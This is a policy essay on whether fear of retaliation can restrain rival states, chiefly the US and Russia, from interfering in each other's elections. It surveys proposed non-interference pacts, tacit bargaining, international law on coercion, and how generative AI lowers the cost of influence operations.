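# Will reciprocity restrain AI-powered election interference between rival states?

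## What election interference is and what mutual restraint would mean

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, an account with few followers posted two fake videos on X. They made a baseless accusation against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas. One drew roughly 857,000 views within a day, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). Researchers at Clemson University and elsewhere traced the videos to a Russian operation they call Storm-1516, which often films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes the link only as "likely", and Moscow has previously denied interfering in US elections.

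From here on, election interference means any deliberate attempt by a foreign state to affect another state's election. The practice is about as old as elections. In an interview for the Ralph Bunche Institute's *Inside Jobs*, the political scientist Dov Levin recalled that European powers meddled in the choice of popes, and that Russia and others interfered in Poland's royal elections so often that "Polish elections" became a byword for foreign meddling. Alexander Hamilton defended the Electoral College partly as a barrier to such meddling, but by the mid-1790s foreign powers were trying to pick George Washington's successor.

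### Influence operations and tampering

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway what voters, candidates or parties think or do. Tampering means disrupting the conduct of an election or altering rolls, ballots or counts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (October 2026) gives examples of both. Its examples of influence operations are state propaganda channels, covert disinformation and secret campaign money. Its examples of tampering are bomb threats to polling places, ransomware attacks that lock up voting data, and break-ins that change who may vote or how the machines count.

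American officials often use "election interference" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (National Intelligence Council, 2021) uses "election influence" for the whole field and "election interference" only for efforts aimed at the technical side, which covers registering voters, casting and counting ballots, and reporting results. In October 2026 Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told reporters that nothing suggested a capability or intent to do "interference", by which he meant tampering. In the same sentence he described a "pretty robust influence environment" (Matishak, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, 2026). Anyone who took "interference" in its everyday sense would conclude from the first half of that sentence that Russia was leaving the election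 alone.

Hacking can be part of an influence operation or an attack on the voting itself. Iranian agents hacked Donald Trump's campaign in 2024 but did not tamper with ballots. A state that leaks stolen emails to change voters' minds is running an influence operation, even though the theft is a crime. Spreading false claims that the count was rigged is also an influence operation. The National Intelligence Council found that Iran and Russia spread such claims in 2020, but found no sign that any foreign actor had tried to alter the voting itself.

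Two rival states would probably find it easier to agree not to tamper with voter rolls or vote counts than to agree not to influence each other's voters, because tampering has a clear boundary. A state has either altered a voter roll or it has not, whereas influence operations blend into broadcasting, lobbying and ordinary diplomacy. The Council suggested that some governments may see this continuum as an advantage, because it makes election-focused efforts harder for Washington to single out and respond to.

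### Overt and covert acts

An act is overt if the target's public knows before election day that a foreign state is behind it and intends it to affect the vote. Otherwise it is covert. Levin's example of an overt act is from Kenya in 2013, when Johnnie Carson, then a US assistant secretary of state, threatened serious consequences if Uhuru Kenyatta won. The covert example is Russia's campaign of hacks, leaks and fake news in the 2016 US election.

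Many methods work only overtly or only covertly. Voters must hear a threat for it to influence them, but if a government spreads fake news under its own name, local authorities will block or debunk it. A state that wants to retaliate knows whom to target after an overt act, but after a covert one it first needs attribution, which means establishing which state is behind an operation with enough confidence to act.

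### Levin's two tests

Much of the historical evidence comes from a dataset that Levin built, the Partisan Electoral Intervention by the Great Powers dataset, or PEIG. It records something narrower than election interference. As Levin (2016), in *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers*, defines it, a partisan electoral intervention has to pass two tests:

- **Intent.** The state acted in order to help or hurt one side in an election for the executive, meaning the presidency or the government.
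- **Cost.** The act clearly carried a significant cost. This may fall at once, like the expense of a covert operation, or later, like the prestige a state loses when its public threat fails.

Secret campaign money for a favoured party passes both tests, as does a public and specific threat by an official of the intervening state. A candidate's photo opportunity with a foreign leader does not qualify if nothing concrete comes of it. Foreign aid that helps a country hold a free election does not qualify either, unless the donor then tries to affect the result.

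Levin's worked example is Thailand in 1969. US documents show that Washington secretly gave millions of dollars to one party, the UTPT, before the parliamentary election, which meets the cost test. According to the records of the 303 Committee, the US government body that approved the money, it was meant to improve the party's chances, which meets the test of intent. Levin checked pre-election press coverage and later histories, found no sign that the Thai public had known, and coded the case as covert.

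PEIG covers only the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. The first version runs from 1946 to 2000, and *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) extends it to 2014. The two tests also exclude much of the election interference that worries people now. They would exclude the Talarico videos, because a Senate seat is not part of the executive, and an operation that tried to make Americans distrust the vote count without favouring any side.

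The line between helping an election and helping a candidate is more contentious. *Rules and Allies* (2019), which uses a separate dataset, also draws it, coding support for the electoral process apart from support for candidates. For organisations funded largely by one government, such as America's National Democratic Institute, Levin asks whether the help was open to all parties or designed for only one side. These are sensible rules for a scholar, but a government on the receiving end has no obligation to accept them. Goldsmith (2017), in *On the Russian Proposal for Mutual Noninterference in Domestic Politics*, argued that authoritarian rivals care most about American activity that they see as disrupting their domestic order, including programmes that help their citizens get around online censorship. An American official may regard such a programme as neutral support for free speech,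 while a Russian official regards it as the same kind of interference that Washington complains of. If the two sides cannot agree on what counts as interference, they will also struggle to agree on what each must stop doing.

### The vocabulary of restraint

Rival states have no central authority to enforce cooperation between them, so Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, concluded that whatever produces it must be compatible with self-help. Reciprocity is the obvious candidate. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Relations*, say it commonly means responding in kind to what another actor does. A state that reciprocates would return interference as well as restraint.

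Several other terms are close in meaning to reciprocity, and an example from the trenches of the First World War helps to distinguish them. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes quiet sectors of the Western Front where the same units faced each other for long periods and often avoided harming each other.

Each side brought up its food by roads that the other side's guns could reach. This is mutual vulnerability, and it exists whether or not anyone fires. It can also be uneven. The artillery sat further back and suffered less from retaliation than the infantry did, so it had less reason to keep things quiet.

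Reciprocity means treating others according to how they treat you. In the First World War, one British soldier wrote that his unit seldom used rifle grenades because the Germans sent back three for every one. Snipers shot holes in cottage walls to demonstrate their skill, so that nobody would mistake their restraint for weakness.

In a tacit agreement, each side holds back because the other does, without any spoken or written promise. In the trenches of the First World War, for example, both sides stopped shooting when ration parties went out after dark, and within a couple of nights the men were laughing and talking on the way back. Soldiers also made explicit truces by shouting across no-man's-land, but the generals found these easy to suppress and court-martialled several soldiers. The unspoken arrangements lasted longer, until headquarters began ordering raids that no unit could fake.

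A restraint norm is a shared expectation that certain things are not done, and it shapes conduct even when breaking it would bring an advantage. In the First World War, after a salvo landed during a calm spell, a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blamed the Prussian artillery. Axelrod reads the apology as real regret at a breach of trust, and much more than an effort to avoid retaliation.

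Game theory's explanation of the soldiers' behavior in the trenches is disputed. A post on the political science site Good Authority calls Axelrod's reading wrong, and Joanne Gowa made the same point in a 1986 review. The terms still apply because they describe what the soldiers did without explaining why.

A tacit agreement not to interfere in elections would be hard to see. If Moscow and Washington left each other's elections alone, an outsider would observe only that nothing had happened, which would also be the case if neither had any interest in interfering. For example, the National Intelligence Council judged with high confidence that China considered trying to change the outcome of the 2020 US presidential election but did not do so. The council's explanation was that Beijing wanted stable relations and thought neither result was worth the risk of "getting caught meddling". The intelligence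 community's senior cyber analyst dissented in part, and thought that China had taken some steps against Trump. Fear of exposure played a part in the restraint the council described, but the council did not say that China was returning an American favour or feared an American reply in kind.

Norms can also come to permit interference. The Council warned that as more governments try to influence US elections, others may come to see the practice as acceptable international behaviour.

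A non-interference pledge is an explicit promise, written or spoken, to stay out of another state's domestic politics. Vladimir Putin proposed one in September 2020, inviting the United States to exchange guarantees of non-interference that would extend to "electoral processes" (The Washington Times, 2020). Proposals differ on what a pledge should contain. *Can Washington and Moscow Agree to Limit Political Interference?* (Charap and Timofeev, 2019), written by an American and a Russian, suggested a code of conduct under which neither government would publish politically significant information that its agencies had obtained, or authorise state-funded bodies to buy political advertisements on social media. Each would also wait for international observers to report before publicly judging the other's elections. *US-Russian Non-Interference Pact* (Saradzhyan, 2020) proposed a narrower deal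 that would bind governments and whatever they fund, but not independent media or campaign groups.

States that are not rivals can also pledge restraint. Robert Knake, whose argument appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *New Cyber Brief*, wanted the United States and other democracies to agree not to interfere in foreign elections. Such an agreement might help a norm develop, but it differs from two adversaries holding back because each fears the other.

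### The rival's own election and a third country's

Election interference between rivals can take two forms, which have very different implications for reciprocity. In the first, one rival intervenes in the other's own election, as the United States did in Russia's 1996 presidential election and Russia did in America's in 2016. In the second, the rivals back opposing sides in a third country's election, as Washington and Moscow did in Italy in 1948 and Chile in 1970. Levin calls this a double intervention, and it is rare, with seven cases in the first version of the PEIG dataset. Histories of the subject cover both forms, so it is easy to draw conclusions about one from cases of the other.

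Reciprocity restrains a state by exposing it to the same treatment it gives others. If Russia interferes in an American election, the United States can in principle reply inside Russia, and a Russian leader who expects this has a reason to hold back. In Italy's 1948 election, by contrast, neither superpower's own government was at stake. Soviet help for one side might draw American help for the other, which made the election harder to win but did not affect politics in Moscow. A superpower that held back would have let its rival interfere unopposed. Italy, the target, could not retaliate in kind against either superpower.

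A state could punish meddling in an ally's election by interfering in the meddler's own. But it would have to link the two deliberately, and the other side would have to understand the link.

Whether an election counts as a third country's depends on which two rival states are being considered. Storm-1516 has also targeted Germany, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). For Russia and Germany, this is direct interference, to which Germany could consider a direct reply, but for Russia and the United States it is competition in a third country.

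### What generative AI adds, and the question

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. An interfering state can use it to produce fluent prose in the target's language, faked photographs and footage, copies of real people's voices, and invented personas that remain convincing in conversation. It can also help with planning, for instance by suggesting which audiences to approach and drafting a different message for each. This work used to require a team of people who knew the language, but much of it is now cheap for both the interfering state and a state that wants to respond.

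Will rivals that can interfere in each other's elections hold back for fear of retaliation, and does AI make such restraint more or less likely? Some expect restraint because governments that face each other election after election can learn, much as the battalions did, that interference brings interference in return. Others, including Goldsmith, Charap and Timofeev, think restraint is possible but would have to be negotiated, since defences and threats have not stopped the interference. Sceptics expect no lasting restraint, because the rivals disagree about what interference is, cannot easily check whether the other has stopped, and may not have the same amount to lose.

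## The case that rivals can learn to leave each other's elections alone

People who think rivals can learn restraint disagree about how it would happen. Some want the governments to negotiate. Others want the United States to give up covert interference first and then press everyone else to follow. A few writers on cyber conflict and covert war expect limits to grow out of what rivals do to each other, without an explicit agreement.

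### A negotiated bargain

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had served in George W. Bush's Justice Department, made the case for a deal soon after Russia interfered in the 2016 election. In *Contrarian Thoughts on Russia and the Presidential Election*, Goldsmith (2017) wrote that a state under threat from abroad can strengthen its defences, threaten the attacker with something worse, or make a deal in which both sides give something up. He thought Washington concentrated on defence and threats and neglected deals.

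He had little hope for defence, because the United States had too many soft targets and kept discovering new ones only after an attack. Recent evidence supports his judgement. O'Neill (2026), in *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, is unsure whether American election security can adapt as fast as foreign capabilities grow. In October 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations reported that the Trump administration had scaled back its efforts against foreign election disinformation.

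Goldsmith thought threats were little better. The United States has enormous military and cyber power, but it cannot credibly threaten to use it against operations that fall well short of an armed attack. It also struggles to prove publicly who was responsible. Because Americans depend so heavily on digital networks, he expected the United States to fare worse if the two sides kept retaliating against each other.

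To find something the United States could trade, Goldsmith looked at what the Kremlin complains about. Putin had blamed Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, for the protests that followed Russia's parliamentary election in December 2011. In a 2015 pact, Russia and China listed information that harms another state's political system among the main threats to information security. Washington's most plausible concession was therefore its "Internet freedom" initiative, which includes its programmes against online censorship. Goldsmith also counted efforts by American companies and the government to promote certain kinds of speech abroad as part of this initiative. In return, Russia would stay out of American elections. The deal would be an explicit understanding rather than a treaty, and it would still allow spying as such.

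Goldsmith did not think that American promotion of free speech was morally equal to Russian election interference, and he would have preferred the United States to keep promoting it. But he doubted that the country could do so and also get relief from Russian interference. For him, success would mean that Russia did not interfere again as it had in 2016.

Russia offered a mutual pledge of non-interference in the summer of 2017, and a State Department official later said that giving up democracy promotion in Russia was too great a concession. Goldsmith agreed that it was the wrong time for a deal but thought the official's judgment of the trade-off was less obviously right than it sounded. He had worried that Moscow gained more from interfering than it would from American restraint. The offer eased that worry by suggesting otherwise, though he acknowledged that it might itself be an attempt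 at disruption.

A more modest agreement might cover only doxing, the publication of stolen private material. This is attractive because both sides fear being doxed. Kimberly Marten, a Russia specialist at Columbia University quoted by BuzzFeed News, thought Putin might find such an agreement useful because he feared that the United States would release compromising material before Russia's next presidential election.

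In 2019, Charap of the RAND Corporation and Timofeev of the Russian International Affairs Council argued for mutual restraint without asking either side to admit anything. They reasoned that major cyber powers will always be able to influence politics in other countries, and that neither better defences nor threats of punishment are likely to stop them. The United States may even be more vulnerable than Russia, because its media are more open and more fragmented. If neither side can take away the other's ability to interfere, each has to choose not to interfere.

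Charap and Timofeev wanted the talks to cover political interference as a whole. They pointed out that the problem would have been essentially the same if someone had stolen paper copies of the Democratic National Committee's emails from a safe and handed them to WikiLeaks. A deal about cyber operations alone would miss state-funded broadcasting. It would also bring in crime, infrastructure protection and internet governance, which have little to do with elections. To keep such broad talks manageable, they suggested dividing the subject into "baskets", with hacking and leaking in one and state broadcasters in another.

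They expected less from their code of conduct than from a treaty, but they thought that nobody could verify a treaty and that politicians would not risk their careers on one. A code might not end the interference, but it would give each side a standard for judging the other's behaviour, and public promises would make breaches more damaging to the side that committed them. They also warned against assuming that leaders order every hostile act. Agencies and individuals in both countries sometimes act on their own, so a leader who honours a bargain could still appear to break it.

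Saradzhyan, the founding director of the website Russia Matters, argued in 2020 that sanctions and counter-propaganda had not stopped Russian trolls, and suggested more specific terms. Each government would promise not to steal and publish compromising material, hack the vote count, or pay anyone else to do either. Each would also help investigate the other's complaints when evidence supported them, which would give the two sides a way to handle disputes over attribution. Saradzhyan thought even "some respite" would be a gain, because it could help normalise relations between two nuclear powers.

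Saradzhyan refused to extend the deal to independent media and campaign groups because Washington would then have to violate free speech and free assembly. But Goldsmith thought that much of what Moscow would want to stop was American support for free speech in Russia. A narrow deal is therefore easier for Washington to accept but worth less to the Kremlin.

### Giving it up first

In *Banning Covert Foreign Election Interference* (2020), Robert Knake argues that the United States should forbid its own intelligence agencies to interfere covertly in elections, without first requiring any concession from Russia. His argument rests purely on American self-interest. He reasons that the United States had little to fear from retaliation in kind during the Cold War, but the internet now lets almost any adversary interfere at low cost, even in municipal elections. AI has since strengthened this premise.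 According to Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), influence networks linked to China and Russia have used AI tools since at least 2022, and the tools make their work more cost-efficient.

Knake also thinks the United States would lose little. He found little evidence of recent covert American interference. Of 53 known covert US interventions between 1946 and 2000, he counted only four in which the favoured side won by less than five points, a margin small enough that the help might have decided the race.

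His plan has four main steps:

1. The president amends Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies, to ban interference in foreign elections.
2. Congress bars the agencies from spending money on it, because a later president could undo the order with a signature.
3. The State Department persuades other democracies, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and the European allies, to accept the same norm.
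4. The coalition opens talks with Russia and prepares to sanction states that carry on.

The same executive order already bans assassination but does not define it. Government lawyers have read the term so narrowly that, by Knake's account, the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani did not count. He therefore wants the new ban to come with a definition and a procedure for doubtful cases. He also cites the 2015 US–China accord on commercial espionage as a precedent, though experts dispute how well it worked.

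Overt interference would stay legal. An American president could still endorse a side in a foreign referendum, and a vice president could still threaten to end military aid to Lebanon if parties backed by Hezbollah took power, as Joe Biden once did. Washington could tolerate such a ban, but it would offer Moscow little relief, because many of Moscow's complaints are about things America does openly. Knake's plan therefore relies more on pressure from sanctions than on reciprocity. He would also have the democracies formally renounce covert interference, even if they had already stopped, so that the Russian government could present any agreement at home as a triumph. He would count the plan a success if democracies kept the norm and punished others together for breaking it.

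### Learning the limits from conduct

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that enemies who thoroughly distrust each other can still share an interest in avoiding accidents and unwanted wars. He thought they could reach understandings through tacit bargaining, in which each side acts in a recognisable pattern and looks for one in the other's actions. For example, American bombers on patrol stayed on their own side of certain lines that the Soviets could presumably recognise and, to some extent, monitor.

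Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, apply this idea to cyber conflict. They argue that formal negotiation suits the field badly because America's adversaries either will not negotiate or will not trust signed agreements. But networks keep the rivals in constant contact, which gives each many chances to show what it will and will not tolerate. They therefore support "persistent engagement", a strategy that US Cyber Command set out in 2018, under which American operators continuously contest their opponents' campaigns. Fischerkeller and Harknett expect this contact to produce understandings about acceptable behaviour, some of which might later become formal agreements.

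Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*, call the contest between states in cyberspace "agreed competition". They adapted the term from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's "agreed battle", in which both sides accept limits without fully sharing an understanding of them or consciously trading concessions. In cyberspace, the agreed range runs from doing nothing up to, but not including, operations with effects equivalent to an armed attack. States compete hard within this range and avoid going beyond it.

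Russian election interference falls inside the range, but Fischerkeller and Harknett deny that the United States has accepted it as legitimate. In their view, the rivals have settled the outer boundary and are still working out what is acceptable within it. A few months later, they wrote in *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence ‘Agreed Competition’* (2019) that states had tacitly ruled out little else.

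Their example of a limit that does seem to hold is on currency manipulation. North Korea steals currency by hacking and the United States tries to stop it, but both appear to avoid manipulating the currency itself, which would undermine the whole financial system. They are more tentative about politics. Each power may have its own idea of what is central to its "political integrity", and a state could signal what it is able to do, hold back at first and see whether the other side also holds back. Where restraint does not become mutual, they expect campaigns and counter-campaigns to continue.

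Some limits are easier to find in this way than others. Fischerkeller (2018), in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, follows Schelling in looking for lines that are simple, obvious and all-or-nothing. A ban on any use of nuclear weapons is such a line, whereas a ban on only large ones would need an arbitrary size limit. American policy on elections does poorly by this standard. Fischerkeller examined a 2018 House bill, built partly on earlier executive orders, aimed at states "interfering with or undermining" election processes by tampering with or misappropriating data. That wording leaves unclear how much undermining is too much. A rule against tampering would come closer to meeting Schelling's standard than a rule against influence operations.

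Fischerkeller also expects tacit limits to be lopsided. China might tolerate American spying on its internet censorship system but not attempts to disable it. The United States could respect that limit and still fund its internet freedom programmes, so it would give up less than Goldsmith expected.

For Fischerkeller and Harknett, success means stable expectations and no slide into armed conflict. Rivals could achieve both while continuing to interfere in each other's elections. In Lawfare, James Miller and Neal Pollard credited the theory with promoting learning on both sides, but disagreed that an agreed competition could exist in cyberspace alone. Their objection matters for elections because a state that stops hacking can still send money or step up its broadcasts.

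The political scientist Austin Carson studies how rivals cooperate by keeping each other's secrets. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, Winter-Levy's (2019) review of Carson's book *Secret Wars*, begins with the air war over Korea. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved and that Soviet pilots were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. Moscow hid this, and Washington kept the secret. Publicity might have led hawks at home to demand a wider war, and by staying silent each government signalled to the other that it wanted to keep the conflict limited. Carson compares the arrangement to a theatre in which the rivals move dangerous acts backstage, where they can see each other but the public cannot see them.

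In Carson's cases, success means that the war stays limited, even though the covert intervention continues. In a 2019 interview with E-International Relations (*Austin Carson*), he acknowledged that collusion may even encourage intervention by making it less risky. He also said that secrecy in peacetime covert action often has other causes, so his theory does not cover most election interference. Silence about election interference also does harm that silence over Korea did not, because voters cannot discount a foreign operation that their own government is helping to hide.

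Carson applied a related argument to elections in a 2017 article for Good Authority, which examined the Obama administration's covert reply to Russia's 2016 operation. The administration reportedly placed code in sensitive computer systems where Moscow was bound to find it. A secret warning works only if the target understands and believes it. Carson thought Moscow had probably understood the warning, but he could not tell whether Moscow believed it, since a single operation by an outgoing president may have seemed to show little commitment. Russia interfered again in the 2020 election.

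### Restraint over AI

The rivals have begun to discuss mutual restraint over AI in weapons rather than elections. In November 2026 The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three powers were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed an official US–China dialogue on military AI, which would build on the two countries' November 2024 understanding about nuclear command.

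Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, each side had its own reasons and neither's restraint depended on the other's. Tsinghua University's CISS and the Brookings Institution have also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since 2019. Charap and Timofeev wanted a similar channel for election interference, though theirs would have included a few serving officials.

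These precedents do not carry over easily to elections. An AI error that launched a missile would be a disaster for both sides, and so would a naval collision that started a war, which the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement was meant to prevent. *What Did Biden Achieve in Geneva?* (Nye, 2021) takes that agreement as a model for rough rules in cyberspace. But a successful influence operation hurts one side and may help the other, so a state that holds back gives up something it wants.

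### What must be true for the view to hold

For reciprocity to work, leaders on both sides must fear interference at home more than they value interfering abroad. Putin's complaints about foreign interference in 2011 suggest that he fears it, but any leader facing protests has reason to blame foreigners.

Each state must also be able to recognise a breach and trace it while a response still matters. Levin (2020), in *How to Manage the Threat of Foreign Election Interference*, doubts this, because covert interveners are seldom exposed during the campaign or soon after it. He also considers a complete ban unenforceable. Even when the evidence is good, the election's winner decides how to respond, and has no incentive to punish a foreign government for helping. Knake's coalition could partly solve this, because other democracies could impose sanctions when the new government would not. Leaders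 must also control the people who act in their name, or an unauthorised operation could end the arrangement.

Tacit restraint must also be visible to the other side, which is hard when restraint means doing nothing. A government could show that it has the means to interfere and then leave them unused, much as Obama's officials did with the code they placed in Russian systems. But the rival would have to read the unused access as restraint rather than preparation for an attack.

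## The case that they will not

Sceptics have two reasons to doubt that fear of retaliation will keep rivals out of each other's elections. Some accept that reciprocity restrains states in other fields but think it cannot work in this one, because the rivals do not agree on what to give up, a democracy cannot promise enough, and an authoritarian government has less to lose. Levin's research supports a second doubt. He argues that powers interfere because of who is standing and who wants their help. If so, neither retaliation nor AI has much effect on whether they interfere.

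### No shared idea of interference

In December 2011, the day after Russia's fraud-ridden parliamentary election, Hillary Clinton told a meeting of foreign ministers in Vilnius that Russians deserved "fair, free, transparent elections". A member of her delegation recalled in *What Happened Indeed* (The American Interest, 2017) how angry the speech made Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister. Putin blamed Clinton for the protests that followed, saying her speech had "sent a signal" to American agents in Russia. New laws soon hampered GOLOS, a network of election monitors that American experts had trained and several Western governments supported. In September 2012 Russia expelled the US Agency for International Development, and Lavrov gave GOLOS as one of the reasons.

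Washington does not regard the speech or the grants as interference. A 2018 Carnegie Endowment essay concedes that American democracy promotion tries to shape other countries' politics and serves American interests. But it argues that, unlike Russian meddling, this work does not systematically spread lies, favour particular candidates or damage voting systems. The Nation's *The Long History of US-Russian 'Meddling'*, however, counts American money for Russian media and civic groups as meddling. It also counts Clinton's criticism and Joe Biden's advice to Putin in 2011 not to return to the presidency, which is advice Americans would hardly welcome from Putin about their own candidates.

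The Carnegie essay describes grants to election monitors fairly well, but before Russia's 1996 presidential vote Washington also backed an International Monetary Fund loan to help Boris Yeltsin win. Levin told the Ralph Bunche Institute that the loan was worth about $15 billion in today's money. A Russian official who remembers 1996 has some reason to doubt that later American programmes were neutral.

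The disagreement extends well beyond elections. The Nation's *Time to Pursue an International Cyber Treaty?* describes talks on cyber security in which the United States wanted police forces to cooperate against online crime, while Russia and China wanted a treaty about sovereignty and stability. Americans feared that such a treaty would excuse censorship.

It is therefore hard to write a promise both sides would think fair. When Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, brought the non-interference proposal to Washington in July 2017, the former Clinton delegate saw it as an insulting trade in which Russia would stop stealing messages from Americans and deceiving them if the United States stopped trying to make Russian elections honest. Goldsmith thought a very similar trade was worth exploring.

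Supporters of a deal reply that the two governments can agree on what to stop doing without agreeing on what they have done. Charap and Timofeev, for example, offered no common account of 2016. Similarly, Joseph Nye argued in Project Syndicate's *Rules of the Cyber Road for America and Russia* that diplomacy is still possible even though treaties are difficult, because the difference between a cyber weapon and an innocent program may be one line of code, or only the user's intent.

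A list of forbidden acts could cover troll farms, whose staff post under false names, and the publication of stolen emails. The dispute over definitions, though a strong objection to a broad pledge, is therefore a weaker one to a pledge about a few specific acts.

### Whether deception can be coercion

International law has a rule against intervention, but it does not settle the dispute. The rule belongs to customary international law, which consists of practices that states follow because they accept them as legally binding. The International Court of Justice set out its content in 1986 in *Nicaragua v. United States*, a case about American support for the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. An act breaks the rule if it meets two conditions:

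- It bears on something that the other state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system.
- It uses coercion, which the Court called the "very essence" of prohibited intervention.

The Court ruled that American support for the contras broke the rule against intervention, and that even funding them was an act of intervention. It also found no general right to help an opposition in another country because its cause seems worthy. That finding makes it harder for governments to defend partisan help as support for democracy. But the contras were an armed force, so the judgment does not show that secretly funding a peaceful political party would be unlawful.

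The Court did not define coercion, and states have not agreed on a definition since. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Revisiting Coercion* (2023) distinguishes two meanings. In coercion as extortion, one state threatens or harms another to make its government change course. In coercion as control, one state takes away another's ability to carry out its own choices, perhaps without the other state's leaders noticing. Secretly changing vote totals would be coercion in the second sense, even without a threat.

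There is little legal disagreement about tampering with election results. Wheatley's *Cyber Operations Targeting Democracy* quotes the State Department's legal adviser (2016) and Britain's attorney general (2018), who both considered manipulating another country's results by cyber means a breach of international law.

Deceiving voters is much more contentious. The legal scholar Jens Ohlin accepted that Russia used deception to influence the 2016 election, but argued that "deception is not the same thing as coercion". He focused on the method, and reasoned that a voter who has read a lie can still vote either way. Michael Schmitt, another legal scholar, thought the hidden source made the difference. He argued that voters who do not know a foreign power is addressing them cannot fairly judge what they read, so they lose some control over who governs them.

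Lipovský (2024), in *Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations*, weighs both arguments and ends up closer to Schmitt's position. He would judge an operation by its scale and reach instead of its method, but he admits that the practice and stated opinions of governments do not yet confirm this reading. Only 15 states explained their positions in a United Nations compendium published in 2021. Germany, among the most receptive, said that cyber activities might be comparable to coercion if they substantially disturbed the political system, for example by badly eroding trust in public institutions or dissuading large groups from voting. Norway's statement also covered operations that steal confidential information and publish it to sway opinion.

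Wheatley (2020), in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle*, argues that disinformation campaigns meant to manipulate a population's views already violate the non-intervention principle. A paper from the R Street Institute argues that the principle should cover covert deception.

Whether deceiving voters breaches the prohibition of intervention affects how a victim may retaliate. A state that suffers a breach may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, if it can attribute the breach to another state and meet some further conditions (CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention* sets out the link). If deceiving voters is not a breach, the victim gains no such right, but it could run a similar campaign of its own without breaking the prohibition either.

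The broader reading would also suit Washington better than Moscow. It would prohibit covert deception but might allow an open threat to cut a country's aid if a candidate Washington opposed won. In the Nicaragua case, the Court did not treat embargoes and the withdrawal of economic aid as prohibited intervention, though Lipovský points out that it gave the question only a sentence. Washington has made such threats openly. In Levin's most recent example, Donald Trump threatened before Argentina's October 2025 legislative election to withhold a $20 billion aid package if Javier Milei's party lost.

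Rivals can observe a limit without agreeing on its legal basis, as soldiers in the trenches did when they held their fire. The legal consensus on tampering gives rivals an obvious place to start, but the law does not yet give them a line on influence operations that both can recognise.

### What a democratic government cannot promise

In *Russia Wants a Deal with the United States on Cyber Issues* (2018), Alex Grigsby of the Council on Foreign Relations gave three reasons why the United States kept turning Russia down. Russia had asked for cooperation at least three times in two years, proposing a joint working group on cyber security, the pledge of non-interference and, for the Helsinki summit, language on preventing attacks on critical infrastructure.

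American officials doubted that Russia was sincere. While it was making these offers, its operators had compromised voter databases in at least two states, taken over more than 500,000 consumer routers and tried to get inside American electrical utilities. An agreement was also politically difficult, because any deal between Trump and Putin would have looked suspicious while Robert Mueller was investigating Russia's role in Trump's election.

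Grigsby's remaining reason, which would apply under any president, is that keeping a promise to stay out of Russian politics would depend on people whom the US government does not control. According to Grigsby, the Kremlin believed that the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records that journalists published in 2016, were a CIA plot. It also seemed to think that the White House could fire journalists. If an American newspaper exposed corruption among Putin's associates, the Kremlin would conclude that the US government had broken its promise. Goldsmith's proposed concession has the same weakness, because it includes efforts by American companies to promote free speech abroad.

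Saradzhyan's answer was to limit the promise to governments and whatever they fund. Washington could then keep the promise, but Moscow would not necessarily believe it was doing so. The limit also leaves a gap for Russian groups like the Internet Research Agency, the troll farm that posed as American activists in 2016. It was a private company funded by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, and Lipovský describes its relationship with the Russian government as unclear. Each government could therefore blame private citizens for what the other took to be official policy.

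Doubts about sincerity are easier to answer. Russia would say that its operations could have been avoided if Washington had accepted its proposals, and Marten (2017) argued in *How To Protect Average Americans From Russian Hacks* that the United States would lose nothing by finding out whether an accord might work. Even Grigsby thought the two sides were still dealing with each other. American officials kept meeting Russian cyber experts after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014, even though they had cut cooperation elsewhere. Moscow reportedly used a dedicated hotline to complain about malicious activity coming from the United States against the Sochi Olympics. Grigsby thought quiet talks between working diplomats might achieve more than a leaders' summit. A private channel would at least let one side ask about a suspicious act before retaliating.

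### Less to lose at the polls

Retaliation in kind works best against a leader who could lose an election. Putin's government disqualifies or jails rivals and controls broadcast news. In March 2012, according to official results, 99.82 per cent of voters in Chechnya chose Putin. China holds no competitive national election. If a foreign video can make an American president lose office but cannot do the same to Putin or Xi, the American threat to respond in kind is much weaker than the Russian or Chinese one.

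The former Clinton delegate thought this argument misjudged Putin. According to the American Interest essay, Putin is terrified that he could lose even an unfair election. After the 2011 vote, tens and then hundreds of thousands of Russians protested, many of them successful people with young families, and analysts wondered whether Putin would survive the presidential election the following March. Marten assumes the same fear in suggesting that Putin might want an agreement on doxing.

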